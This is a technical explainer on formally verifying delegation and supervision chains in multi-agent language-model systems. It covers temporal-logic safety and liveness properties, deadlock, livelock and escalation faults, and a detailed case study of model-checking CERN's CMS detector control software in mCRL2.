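# Formal verification of delegated supervision chains in multi-agent AI deployments

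## Supervision chains and the basic ideas of formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical models to check whether a system can ever do something its designers forbid, or can run forever without doing something they require. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and the steps between them, writes the requirement as a formula, and runs a program that checks the formula against every sequence of steps the description allows. A supervision chain is a hierarchy in which each agent takes commands from the one above, delegates work to those below and reports upward, often with a human at the top. The faults of interest in such a chain lie in its messages: commands that get no answer, agents that wait for each other forever, and problems that never reach anyone able to act on them.

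Supervision chains are older than language models. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, controls a detector with software organised as a supervision chain. The members of newer chains are language-model agents, whose behaviour is much harder to specify in advance.

### Agents, delegation and levels

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next action, such as calling a tool (for example, a database or an email account), delegating a sub-task, or moving a robot. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, uses roughly this definition and stresses that many of these actions are irreversible, such as a payment or a deployment that takes down a service.

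Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a task involves transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing the work, so somebody has to stay accountable for the outcome. Supervision chains use hierarchical delegation, in which an orchestrating agent gives work to a sub-agent. The paper distinguishes this from delegation between peers.

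One reason for having levels in a supervision chain is that companies keep personnel records, source code and customer accounts behind separate access rights, so an agent that needs something outside its own department has to ask another agent for it. Another is that an overseer's attention is limited. Tomašev and colleagues take the concept of span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can handle, from research on organisations and apply it to people who oversee agents. At some number of agents, the overseer tires and the error rate rises.

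Adding levels also reduces the number of messages the top agent receives. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) works through a case with nine workers who each vote yes or no. A single supervisor receives nine messages. If three leads each collect three votes and report to the top agent, it receives only three, although the total number of messages rises from nine to twelve. The final decision stays the same if each lead passes up its count of yes votes. If each lead passes up only its majority verdict, the decision changes for 54 of the 512 possible vote patterns, and with workers who independently err 20 percent of the time, its error rate rises from 1.96 to 3.02 percent. A middle level that shortens reports can therefore change the outcome even when every agent in it works as designed.

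Developers can build such levels with ordinary tools. Krishnamaneni and Kurni checked the documentation of four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the OpenAI Agents SDK) and found that each has a supervisor pattern and the parts developers need to build deeper hierarchies. Because this was an audit of documentation, it doesn't show how well the nested hierarchies run.

Tomašev and colleagues worry about agents that carry out any instruction short of a clear violation. Longer chains of such agents add risk because misreadings get passed along. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, a slight misreading by B reaches C without anyone questioning it.

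### A chain of five

For example, a human H might ask an orchestrator O for a monthly sales report. O passes the data work to a team lead L, which has worker W1 extract the revenue figures and worker W2 extract the costs. O and L are each a worker to the level above and a supervisor to the level below.

Two commands travel down the chain: do(t), to request task t, and cancel(t), to call it off. Four status reports travel up: working, done, failed and blocked. A worker reports blocked when it needs something it cannot get by itself, such as a password. We assume that O sends cancel(t) only after L reports failed or blocked, or after H calls off the job.

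Deployed systems use a very similar vocabulary. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for agent tasks lists the states working, completed, failed and canceled, as well as "input required" for a task that cannot continue until the user supplies something. Completed, failed and canceled are terminal, but "input required" only interrupts the task and leaves it open, as blocked does in the example.

A transition system is a model made of the states a system can be in and the steps between them, with one state marked as the start. L, which starts in idle, looks like this:

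| State of L | Message | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| idle | receives do(t) from O | delegating |
| delegating | sends do(t1) to W1, then do(t2) to W2 | waiting |
| waiting | receives working, or the first done | waiting |
| waiting | receives the second done | finished |
| waiting | receives failed or blocked from a worker | in trouble |
| waiting | receives cancel(t) from O | stopping |
| finished | sends done to O | idle |
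| in trouble | sends that failed or blocked on to O | on hold |
| on hold | receives cancel(t) from O | stopping |
| stopping | sends cancel(t1) to W1, then cancel(t2) to W2, then failed to O | idle |

The table combines some steps and omits the working reports that L could send to O. L has twelve states when its steps are written out one message at a time, with separate states for one and two missing results and for the two kinds of trouble.

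A worker needs only three states: idle, busy and held. The command do(t1) moves W1 from idle to busy. If W1 then reports working, it stays busy. If it reports done or failed, it returns to idle, and if it reports blocked, it moves to held. The command cancel(t1) returns it to idle from either busy or held. For brevity, workers don't have to report when L cancels them.

A state of the combined system lists the state of each agent. For example, (waiting, busy, idle) means that L is waiting, W1 is busy and W2 is idle. If sending and receiving a message count as one step, do(t1) changes the states of L and W1 together and leaves W2's unchanged. When either worker could report next, the combined system includes both orders. L has 12 states and each worker has 3, which gives 12 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. Many of these never occur (L is never idle while a worker is busy), but each additional agent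 multiplies the number of combinations by its own number of states. This growth is called state explosion.

The table deliberately leaves out how a language model thinks. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a system, AgentVerify, that treats the model as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside a finite-state machine. The machine has a branch for each option the model could choose. Similarly, a busy W1 may report done, failed or blocked, and the search must cover all three. The drawback is that the transition system does not represent whether the revenue figures are right.

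### Safety, liveness and the search for a counterexample

Requirements on a transition system come in two main kinds. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. One for L is that it never counts the job as finished while a worker is still busy. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else, has the operator G for "always":

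$$G\,\neg\big(\text{L finished} \wedge (\text{W1 busy} \vee \text{W2 busy})\big)$$

The L in the table satisfies this formula because it enters finished only on the second done. If a programming error let L enter finished on the first done, there would be a short counterexample, a sequence of steps that shows how the property fails: O sends do(t), L sends do(t1) and do(t2), W1 reports done, and L enters finished while W2 is still busy. Any violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps.

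A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. The operator for "eventually" is F. Responsiveness, the requirement that every command is eventually answered, takes this form on the link between O and L:

$$G\,\big(\text{do}(t) \rightarrow F\,\text{answer}(t)\big)$$

Here answer(t) means that L reports done, failed or blocked to O. The formula requires that whenever O commands t, L answers at that moment or later. Reports of working do not count as answers, since an agent could send them forever. The formula sets no deadline, so an answer after a year would satisfy it.

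No finite sequence of steps can refute a liveness property, because the answer might still come in the next step. The counterexample is therefore a loop, consisting of some opening steps followed by a stretch that repeats forever. In the example, W1 repeatedly reports working while L stays in waiting.

Some loops of this sort are artefacts of the model. W2 might be ready to report failed, which would release L, while the model lets W1 take every turn. A fairness assumption excludes that run by requiring that an agent which stays able to act eventually does so. The assumption still allows a run in which W2 finishes and reports done while W1 keeps reporting working forever. W1 is always acting, so the assumption is met, but O never gets an answer. This endless activity without progress is a livelock. H could end it by cancelling the job, but modellers would be unwise to extend the fairness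 assumption to H, because a person may never look.

Model checking automatically searches the states of a model for a violation of a property. If the model is finite, the search either confirms the property or returns a counterexample. According to Dantas and colleagues, temporal logic dominates the literature on specifying the behaviour of language-model agents, and model checking is the most common algorithm behind the tools. They graded the certainty of nine main empirical claims in the field and gave seven the lowest rating. Each of those seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

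Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, give a specification close to the five-member chain. Their "host agent" takes requests from a user, splits them into sub-tasks and delegates these to other agents and tools, much as O does. They wrote 16 temporal-logic properties for the host agent and 14 for the life of a single sub-task. The first of the 16, responsiveness, requires that every user request eventually gets a response in every possible course of events. Their example of safety is an automated financial planner in which the agent that makes investments must not act before another agent has calculated the risk.

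### Three faults that come apart

A chain is unresponsive if some command never gets an answer. It is deadlocked if unfinished agents wait for one another and none of them can take a step. Escalation fails if a problem never reaches an agent or human with the authority to resolve it. A chain can have one of these failures without the others, but they are easy to confuse because a person at the top may see the same silence in each case.

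The example above contains a deadlock. L has delegated both halves of t. W1 reports failed and returns to idle. L reports failed to O and goes on hold, O replies with cancel(t), and L moves to stopping, where its next step is to send cancel(t1) to W1. An idle worker accepts only do, so L waits indefinitely for W1 to accept the cancel. W1 waits for a new task from L, W2 waits for L to receive its report, and O waits for L to confirm the cancellation, so none of them can proceed. A one-line rule that an idle worker accepts and ignores a cancel fixes this. A person reading the table could easily miss the gap, but a model checker would return exactly this sequence.

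In this run, L answered `do(t)` with `failed` before everything stopped, so a check that covers only the `do` commands on that link would have passed. But `cancel(t)` and H's original request remain unanswered.

Even after the repair, O never hears back if the worker reports working forever. This is not a deadlock, because some agent can always take a step. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a method for deriving agent programs that cannot deadlock, but it leaves for future work the case where a call to a language model never returns. A chain built with this method can therefore be free of deadlock while H waits indefinitely.

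For escalation, suppose that W1 lacks a database password that only H can issue, and correctly reports blocked. Suppose also that L has been changed to report every blocked to O as failed, perhaps because its designer wanted a simpler interface. O then cancels the task and reports failed to H. Every do command, including H's, has been answered and no agent is stuck, but H does not learn that a password would have saved the job. Escalation therefore needs a separate formula requiring that whenever a worker is blocked, the news eventually reaches someone who can remove the obstacle.

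Published descriptions sometimes conflate deadlock and livelock. Allegrini and colleagues discuss circular delegation, in which agent A gives a task to B and B gives it back, under the heading of deadlock. It is a deadlock only if both agents then stop and wait. If they keep passing the task back and forth, it is a livelock, which a search for states without a next step will not find.

### How delegation fails in practice

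These problems matter in practice because language-model agents often delegate badly. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built MAST, the first large taxonomy of such failures. They derived it from a close analysis of 150 traces (logs of complete runs) and released a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks. MAST groups failures into three clusters: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in the checking of results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a checking gap in which the later stages of an agent pipeline committed to a confident probability without looking at whether the earlier stages had supplied any substantial evidence. MAST shows that coordination failures are varied and recur across frameworks, but its clusters are broader than the three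 faults above, so they do not translate directly into rates of deadlock or unanswered commands.

The enterprise-workflow benchmark EntCollabBench is closer to a supervision chain. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments, each with its own tools and access rights, and gave the agents 300 tasks such as handling an incident or approving a purchase. Every task needs agents from at least two departments. Three language models vote on whether each agent did its part, using the log of its actions, the reference steps and, for tasks that alter company records, the resulting database changes.

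The best of twelve models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62.00 percent of the tasks, and most completed less than 50 percent. On workflows with several stages, the same model passed 78.33 percent of the individual stages but only half of the full tasks. Strong models often scored above 80 percent when Yu and colleagues graded each role separately, so the failures came largely from the hand-offs.

Those hand-offs went wrong in three recurring ways, which Yu and colleagues illustrate with cases and do not count:

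- An agent never delegated. It carried on alone, even where the instruction named the colleague to involve.
- An agent delegated with too little information. One asked for a change to a help article without including the text. The colleague asked for it, and the first agent ended its run without replying.
- An agent delegated in the wrong order. One asked a tester to edit a file on a code branch that did not exist yet, created the branch afterwards, and never repeated the request.

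A transition system can catch much of this. An L that stays in delegating forever violates a liveness property, and the rule that do(t2) must not precede the result of t1 is a safety property. The missing text is harder to catch, because a model whose only command is do(t) represents a complete request and an empty one identically. The colleague's question would appear in the model as a blocked report with no reply, but the missing text that caused it would not appear.

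These failures persist in newer models. Yu and colleagues tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) tested later models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in more than 2,500 runs over 488 scenarios, and sorted the failures into 20 modes. Their agents act for different people or organisations, so the setting is only partly a supervision chain, and they make claims about which failures occur rather than how often. Most of their runs do have a lead agent, however. Some leads never contacted anyone. Others kept asking the same question after a colleague had replied that the material was unavailable, which in growing teams led to loops that never produced a result. Leads also routinely filed their final answer before colleagues had replied, which the safety formula for L forbids.

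Many such systems communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, more than 150 organisations now support it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that current A2A software has no way to tell a pending request from a deadlock.

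## Modelling commands and status reports: the control software of a CERN detector

To tell a pending request from a deadlock, a supervisor needs at least a record of which commands have not been answered. In the control software of the Compact Muon Solenoid (CMS), a particle detector at CERN, every supervisor in a very large chain keeps such a record. Computer scientists at CERN and Eindhoven University of Technology translated the software's rules into a mathematical model, the clearest full model of a command-and-report hierarchy.

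CMS, one of the four big experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, has seven subdetectors. Its control system switches their hardware on and off and monitors conditions such as voltage, temperature and humidity. *Formalising and analysing the control software of the Compact Muon Solenoid Experiment* (Hwong, Keiren and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 27,500 finite state machines (transition systems with a limited number of states) in this system. The conference paper it grew out of, *Analysing the Control Software of the Compact Muon Solenoid Experiment* (Hwong, Kusters and Willemse, 2011), gives the number as more than 30,000.

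The machines form a tree. Every machine except the top one has one parent, and each can have any number of children. A parent sends commands to its children, and a child sends its state to its parent, so a parent is a supervisor and a child is a worker. Hardware devices usually sit at the bottom. According to Gaspar (2004), engineers first built SMI++, the framework behind the tree, for DELPHI, an earlier CERN experiment.

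A single machine has about five states on average and is easy to understand. The interactions between machines are harder to understand, and the groups in charge of the subdetectors also write their machines in different styles. Hwong and colleagues report that when the system behaved unexpectedly, nobody could trace the root cause.

### The State Manager Language

Engineers write the machines in the State Manager Language (SML). A class in SML defines one type of machine, and the tree can contain many copies of it. For each state, the class has two lists of rules. The when clauses determine how the machine's state follows from its children's states, and the action clauses determine what the machine does when its parent sends a command.

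Hwong and colleagues use the Chamber class as their example. A chamber is part of a subdetector, and its children include high-voltage supplies, low-voltage supplies and temperature monitors. In the state OFF, it has five when clauses:

1. If ANY child is in ERROR or TRIPPED, move to ERROR.
2. If ANY high-voltage child is in RAMPING_UP or RAMPING_DOWN, move to RAMPING.
3. If ALL low-voltage children are in ON and ALL high-voltage children are in STANDBY, move to STANDBY.
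4. If ALL high-voltage children and ALL low-voltage children are in ON, move to ON.
5. If ALL children are in ON and ALL temperature children are in OK, move to ON.

The machine goes through the list from the top and follows the first clause whose condition holds, so a fault takes priority over a change of voltage. After each move, it goes through the when clauses of its new state, so one report from a child can set off several moves in a row. It stops when it reaches a state where none of the conditions hold.

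Clause 5 never has any effect. A child is in one state at a time, so a temperature child in OK is not in ON, and the condition of clause 5 fails whenever the chamber has a temperature child. If the chamber has none, clause 4 applies first. This list is short, but an average class has more than 100 lines, and an engineer reading through one can easily miss a clause that has no effect.

The same state has three action clauses. On the command STANDBY, the chamber sends STANDBY to its high-voltage children and ON to its low-voltage children. On OFF or ON, it passes the command to all its children. The chamber sends each command with a "do" statement, such as "do ON" followed by the children concerned, and continues without waiting for a reply. It marks each recipient as busy until that child next sends its state.

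An action clause uses "if" when it depends on the outcome of a command. The "if" statement blocks until no child named in its condition is busy, and only then evaluates the condition. In a longer version of the STANDBY clause, the chamber switches on the low voltage, waits at an "if" for the replies, and sends ON to the high-voltage children only if all low-voltage children are in the ON state. The clause enforces an order between two groups of children that never communicate with each other.

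### The translation into mCRL2

A model checker needs an exact definition of every step, and the SML code alone did not provide one. Hwong and colleagues supplied the definition by translating each class into mCRL2, a process algebra. A process algebra is a formal language that builds up the behaviour of a system from single actions with a few operators. In mCRL2, p + q is a choice between p and q, p · q is p followed by q, and p || q is p and q running side by side. The three-state worker from the running example looks like this:

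$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Idle} &= \text{receive(do)}\cdot\text{Busy}\\
\text{Busy} &= \text{send(working)}\cdot\text{Busy} + \text{send(done)}\cdot\text{Idle} + \text{send(failed)}\cdot\text{Idle}\\
&\quad + \text{send(blocked)}\cdot\text{Held} + \text{receive(cancel)}\cdot\text{Idle}\\
\text{Held} &= \text{receive(cancel)}\cdot\text{Idle}
\end{aligned}
$$

The equation for Idle has no term for receiving a cancel. This is the gap that led to the deadlock between L and W1.

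mCRL2 also has conditions and data, so a process can carry parameters and act on their values. Groote, Keiren and colleagues (2008), in *The mCRL2 toolset*, describe its purpose as the analysis of abstract models of how software communicates, preferably before anyone builds the software. At CERN the software already existed, so the model had to match it.

Every machine in the tree becomes one process. Its parameters hold everything the machine remembers. The right-hand column shows them for a chamber with one high-voltage child (HV) and one low-voltage child (LV), just after it has sent ON to both:

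| Parameter | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| self, parent | the machine's own name and its parent's | the chamber, its parent |
| s | its current state | OFF |
| chs | for each child: name, last reported state, class, busy mark | HV: OFF, busy; LV: OFF, busy |
| phase | when phase or action phase | action phase |
| cq | queue of commands still to be sent | empty |
| pc | position in the action clause | −1 (clause finished) |

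Two further parameters matter only during startup. The list chs holds the states that the children last reported, so a parent may make decisions using outdated information.

A process alternates between two phases. In the when phase, it works through the when clauses and accepts no messages. Once none of the conditions hold, it sends its state to its parent and switches to the action phase. The parent therefore does not receive the states the process only passed through.

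In the action phase, the process accepts either a state report from a child or a command from its parent. After a report, it updates chs, removes the busy mark and returns to the when phase. After a command, it runs the action clause with that command's name, sends the queued commands and returns to the when phase. If a report arrives while an action clause is still running, the process updates chs but finishes the clause first.

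Messages in the model are handshakes, as in the running example, so sending and receiving form one step. The parent's send_command and the child's receive_command combine into comm_command, and state reports work the same way. A sender must therefore wait until the receiver is ready.

Suppose the parent sends ON to the chamber in the table, and neither child replies until both have their commands:

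1. The chamber receives ON, finds the action clause of that name, and queues ON for HV and LV.
2. It sends both commands and marks both children as busy.
3. It enters the when phase. Both children are still listed as OFF, so no condition holds, and the chamber sends OFF to its parent.
4. HV reports ON. The chamber checks its when clauses again. LV is still listed as OFF, so the chamber sends OFF a second time.
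5. LV reports ON. Clause 4 now holds, so the chamber moves to ON. If none of the when clauses of ON apply, it sends ON to its parent.

The parent has sent one command and received three reports: OFF, OFF and ON.

### What a reply means

"Busy" is misleading here, because the mark records only that a child has not reported since the last command. The parent marked the chamber as busy when it sent ON and removed the mark when the chamber first reported OFF, before either supply had replied to the chamber. A high-voltage supply that answers ON by reporting RAMPING_UP also loses its mark. An "if" that then tests whether the supply is in ON will evaluate to false while the voltage is still rising.

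SML has no message for refusing a command. A machine ignores any command for which its current state has no action clause. Suppose the chamber is in OFF and its parent sends it RESET, for which OFF has no action clause. In the translation, the chamber replies with its current state, OFF, exactly as it did in step 3 after accepting ON. The parent removes the busy mark in both cases and cannot tell from the reply whether the chamber accepted the command. It can only wait and see whether the state changes later.

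The model does record the difference. After the reply, the process performs an action named ignored_command, which is visible to the model checker but not to the parent. An engineer could therefore check, as a safety property, that no machine ever ignores a command. In the running system, a parent would need a separate refusal message to get this information.

Because a receiver in SML ignores any command it has no rule for, the sender never gets stuck on such a command. In the running example, an idle W1 would accept the cancel that caused the deadlock, ignore it and report that it is idle. The disadvantage is that a mistaken command, such as one with a misspelled name, produces no error.

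### Testing the translation

Hwong, Willemse and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of the Control Hierarchy Modeling*, point out that a model's results may not apply to the real system if the model behaves differently from it. They therefore tested the translation in several rounds.

They first discussed the meaning of each construct with the developers of SML. They then translated several machines by hand and stepped through the results in a simulator. This revealed a few misunderstandings of the language and many translation mistakes, so they wrote a program to do the translation. The program consists of one rewriting rule for each construct, and these rules also serve as the formal definition of SML.

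For the last round, Hwong and colleagues ran a model checker on a partly simplified version of the Wheel, a subsystem whose behaviour the engineers already understood fairly well. While the team was working out the translation, the checker occasionally reported a deadlock, and they treated each one as a sign that they had misread SML. Most of the errors concerned which statements block and how parents and children exchange messages.

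The paper does not list these deadlocks, but handshakes can easily produce one kind. Suppose a high-voltage supply trips and is ready to report TRIPPED just as the chamber is ready to send it ON. If the supply takes no commands until it has delivered its report, and the chamber takes no reports until it has sent its command, both wait forever. The final translation avoids this by letting a parent accept reports while it still has commands in its queue. The same rule would have let L receive W2's report while it was trying to send the cancel to W1.

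The final model of the Wheel has no deadlocks. This is weaker evidence about the Wheel itself than it seems, because the team had used the absence of deadlocks to test the translation. If the real Wheel had a deadlock, they might have mistaken it for a translation error and removed it from the model. Hwong and colleagues acknowledge that the correctness of the subsystem was secondary. However, they did not treat every failure as a translation error. When a requirement about responses to commands failed, the developers confirmed that the real machines behave this way, and the team changed the requirement instead of the translation.

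The paper's text and appendix differ on how long an "if" waits. According to the text, it waits for the busy children that its condition names, but under the appendix's translation rules it waits until no child is busy. If the text describes SML correctly, the model waits in cases where the real system would not. For example, a modelled chamber whose "if" concerns only the high voltage would wait forever for a low-voltage supply that never responds, although the real chamber would carry on. The model would also leave out runs in which the chamber moves on early, so verification would miss a fault in one of those runs.

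The hardware model is more idealised. When a device at the bottom of the tree receives ON, it changes to ON and reports ON. Results about the machines above it therefore assume that devices carry out every command they accept.

### The team lead in SML

L, the team lead from the running example, can be written in the same style. We assume that W1 and W2 each have a fixed job, so the command DO needs no further content. Each worker has the states IDLE, WORKING, DONE, FAILED and BLOCKED. DO takes an idle worker to WORKING, and CANCEL returns it to IDLE. In slightly simplified SML, the main states of L are:

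```
state: IDLE
  action: DO
    do DO to ALL workers
    if (ANY worker in_state IDLE) then
      move_to FAILED
    else
      move_to WAITING
    endif

state: WAITING
  when (ANY worker in_state FAILED)         move_to FAILED
  when (ANY worker in_state BLOCKED)        move_to BLOCKED
  when (ALL workers in_state DONE)          move_to DONE
  action: CANCEL
    do CANCEL to ALL workers
    move_to IDLE

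state: BLOCKED
  when (ANY worker in_state FAILED)         move_to FAILED
  when (ALL workers not_in_state BLOCKED)   move_to WAITING
  action: CANCEL
    do CANCEL to ALL workers
    move_to IDLE
```

FAILED and DONE have the same CANCEL clause and no when clauses. O uses CANCEL both to call off a job and to clear a finished one.

This L has five states, compared with twelve in the version that spells out every message. But L now also stores each worker's last state and busy mark, and a model checker has to search those combinations too.

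The "if" in the first clause waits until both workers have replied to DO. A worker that ignored the command is still in IDLE, and L maps this to FAILED. L can detect a refusal only because a worker that accepts DO always changes its state.

Without the clearing step, the test could give the wrong result. Suppose L could receive DO while both workers were still in DONE from last month's report, and suppose the workers had no rule for DO in that state. They would ignore the command and report DONE. L would find no worker in IDLE, move to WAITING, see that all workers were in DONE, and report DONE to O. H would get a report of success for work that nobody had started. This would happen because a state report contains a condition but not the task it belongs to. Adding a task number to each report would prevent the error.

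The when clauses of BLOCKED improve on the earlier L, which stayed on hold until O cancelled the job. Now L returns to WAITING by itself if someone gives W1 the missing password and W1 reports WORKING again. The order of the clauses still needs care, because if one worker fails while the other is blocked, L reports only FAILED and O doesn't learn that the other worker needs help.

### From detector hardware to language-model agents

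The basic scheme also applies to chains of language-model agents. Their supervisors also act on the last reports they received, need a record of pending commands, and combine several reports into one. A modeller can define one class of worker and reuse it. Four assumptions of the CMS model hold less well for agent chains.

Each process in the CMS model has a fixed list of children, whereas a language-model supervisor may create sub-agents during a job. A modeller can allow for this by setting a maximum number of workers and treating the unused ones as absent, but conditions with ALL then become risky. In the translation, a condition on ALL children of a class also holds when there are no such children, so the condition that all workers are done would hold for a lead that had not yet created any.

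**Small sets of states.** A detector component reports one word from a short list, but a language model can report that the figures are "mostly complete, pending a check", and some program or person has to decide whether this counts as WORKING, DONE or BLOCKED. The transition system models only what happens after this decision, so a proof about it cannot show whether the decision was right. Commands raise the same problem. The command ON needs no further detail, but a request to an agent can leave out details it needs, as the help-article case showed.

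Agents usually exchange messages over a network, where a message can wait in a queue. Suppose O cancels a job and immediately requests a new one. W1 answers the CANCEL by reporting IDLE, but the report may reach L after L has sent the new DO. L would then remove W1's busy mark and read the report as a refusal of the new job. This cannot happen in a model that uses handshakes, because W1 has to deliver its report before it can accept another command. A model of networked agents therefore needs explicit queues, which add states. It also has to allow for an agent that reads no commands during a long call to its language model.

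The machine runs the SML class itself, so a translation of the class covers the machine's actual decisions. A prompt does not determine a language model's behaviour in the same way. If a language model decides what L reports, the modeller has to replace the when clauses with a branch for each possible report, as in AgentVerify. In one branch, L reports DONE while W2 is in FAILED, and the model checker will immediately return this as a counterexample.

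Developers can avoid this last problem by leaving the when clauses in ordinary code. The language model would do the task and write the text of the report, while a fixed rule would work out L's state from the states of its workers. That rule could then go through the same kind of translation as a chamber. The method is still used in industry for programs of this sort. *Formalising and analysing SMMT models using the mCRL2 toolset* (van Laarhoven, Bunte and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a state-machine language from which Canon Production Printing generates production code.

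## Unresponsiveness: commands that get no answer

Responsiveness has the same form on every link of a supervision chain:

$$G\,\big(\text{command} \rightarrow F\,\text{report}\big)$$

As before, only done, failed or blocked counts, and the report must concern the task in the command. Suppose that L sends do(t1) to W1 and no such report arrives. There are at least five possible causes:

| Cause | What happened | What L receives |
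|---|---|---|
| Dead worker | W1 crashed after accepting do(t1) | nothing |
| Slow worker | W1 will report done in two hours | nothing yet |
| Livelocked worker | W1 retries the same failing step forever | nothing, or working again and again |
| Lost message | the network dropped do(t1) or W1's report | nothing |
| Overridden command | L sent W1 another command before W1 reported | nothing about t1 |

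The slow worker doesn't violate the formula, which sets no deadline. The other four cases do, and they need different remedies. L can resend a lost message, as long as W1 recognises the task number and doesn't do the work twice. Resending is useless if W1 is dead or livelocked. If L has overridden its own command, nothing is broken. This last case occurs in the running example because a worker that L cancels returns to idle without reporting, so a do(t1) followed by cancel(t1) never gets an answer.

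A model checker can only find causes of unresponsiveness that the model contains. In the CMS model, messages are handshakes, so none can get lost, and the hardware devices obey every command they accept. Any unanswered command in that model therefore comes from the logic of the machines or the order of the commands.

### Four requirements on a CMS subsystem

Hwong and colleagues worked with the developers of the Wheel, the subsystem on which they tested their translation, to write four basic requirements. They checked these on a model with two of the Wheel's twelve sectors:

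1. Absence of deadlock: the system can always take another step.
2. No intermediate states: once a machine has changed its state in the when phase, it doesn't change it again before the action phase.
3. Responsiveness: when a parent sends a command, the child eventually reports the state of the same name, for example ON after the command ON.
4. Progress: every machine always gets to a point where it can change its state.

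The final model meets the first two. The other two failed, and the team weakened both.

The team wrote the requirements in the modal μ-calculus, a logic that can express more than G and F can. With shorter names for the actions, the original responsiveness formula is

$$\nu X.\;[\text{true}]X \,\wedge\, [\text{command}(p,k,c)]\;\mu Y.\,\big(\langle\text{true}\rangle\text{true} \,\wedge\, [\neg\,\text{report}(k,p,c)]\,Y\big)$$

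Here [a]φ means that φ holds after every step of kind a, and ⟨a⟩φ means that some step of kind a is possible and leads to a state where φ holds. The νX part applies the requirement at every point of every run, and the μY part may repeat only finitely often. Together they require that whenever parent p sends command c to child k, the system keeps running until k reports the state named after c, which must happen within finitely many steps. This is stricter than the formula at the start of the section, because a report of OFF or ERROR does not count as an answer to ON.

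The requirement failed because a parent can send a second command immediately after the first. Suppose the parent sends ON to a chamber and then OFF. The chamber passes on both commands, and its high-voltage supply may be off again before the chamber receives the report that the low-voltage supply is on. The chamber then never reports ON, so the first command never gets the answer the formula requires. The developers confirmed that the real machines can do this. They had no reason to treat it as a bug, because a CMS command specifies the parent's requested state, and the OFF command replaces the earlier request for ON.

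The weakened formula changes only the last bracket:

$$[\neg(\text{report}(k,p,c) \vee \text{command}(p,k,\text{any}))]\,Y$$

Under the weakened formula, the wait ends when the child reports the requested state or the parent sends that child another command. If the parent eventually stops sending commands to the child, the last one must still succeed, but the earlier ones need not. The new command can also be the same as the old one, so a parent that keeps sending ON to a chamber that always replies OFF satisfies the formula, although the chamber never switches on.

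For language-model agents, the weakened formula would usually be wrong. A request for the costs doesn't replace an earlier request for the revenue figures, and O wants both. Only a command that withdraws t should release a worker from answering do(t):

$$G\,\big(\text{do}(t) \rightarrow F\,(\text{answer}(t) \vee \text{cancel}(t))\big)$$

It would be better still to make workers confirm a cancellation, because then L would know when W1 has stopped.

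The progress property failed for a similar reason, and the developers again accepted the behaviour as real. The original formula requires that on every run, a machine eventually reaches a point where it can change its state. The weakened formula requires only that from every reachable point, some run leads to such a point. It replaces [true]Y (every next step) with ⟨true⟩Y (some next step).

If W1 reports WORKING forever in the State Manager Language version of L, L never gets to a point where it can leave WAITING, so the original formula fails. The weakened formula still holds, because at each moment W1 could report FAILED and let L move on. A check of the weakened formula would therefore miss this livelock, though it would still catch a machine that has entered a state it can never leave.

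In a December 2010 conference report, Hwong and colleagues list the weakened responsiveness formula and state that all four requirements hold. They do not mention that a stronger version had failed. The report's progress formula is probably a mistake, because in a model without deadlocks it is equivalent to the one that failed.

### The loop in the cooling class

The faults that worried the engineers most were livelocks, because a single badly designed machine can make hardware devices unresponsive. Hwong and colleagues found one in the class ECALfw_CoolingDee, part of the cooling controls. Two of its states have these when clauses:

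```
state: ERROR
  when (ANY child in_state NO_CONNECTION)   move_to NO_CONNECTION
  when (ALL children in_state OK)           move_to OK

state: NO_CONNECTION
  when (ALL children in_state OK)           move_to OK
  when (ANY child in_state ERROR)           move_to ERROR
```

Each list is reasonable by itself, but if one child is in ERROR and another in NO_CONNECTION, the machine alternates between those two states forever. It never finishes its when phase, so the parent receives nothing from it and can't get a new command through, which can leave an entire subsystem unresponsive. Repairing the two children wouldn't help, because the machine never reads their new reports.

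The same fault could easily arise in the L written in State Manager Language. To report a blocked worker to O even when the other worker has failed, a developer might add a clause to FAILED that moves L to BLOCKED when any worker is in BLOCKED. But BLOCKED already has a clause that moves L to FAILED when any worker is in FAILED, so with one worker in each state, L would alternate between the two.

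Loops of this kind depend only on one machine and the states of its children, so finding them doesn't require a model of the whole tree. Hwong and colleagues turned the search into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether the variables in a formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Programs called SAT solvers can often answer this for formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

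Their variable in_state(s, p, i) is true if machine p is in state s after i steps. The machine under examination has number 0, and its children have the numbers 1, 2 and so on. The formula combines three conditions:

- At every step, each machine is in exactly one state, and the children's states stay the same.
- Each step of machine 0 follows its when clauses.
- Machine 0 returns to the state in which it started.

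An assignment that satisfies all three describes a loop. For the cooling class, the solver can return the following one:

| Step | Machine 0 | Child 1 | Child 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ERROR | ERROR | NO_CONNECTION |
| 1 | NO_CONNECTION | ERROR | NO_CONNECTION |
| 2 | ERROR | ERROR | NO_CONNECTION |

This method is a form of bounded model checking, which looks for counterexamples up to a fixed length. Such a search usually can't rule out longer counterexamples, but here n steps are enough for a machine with n states, because any longer run repeats a state. A similar argument limits how many children the search has to include.

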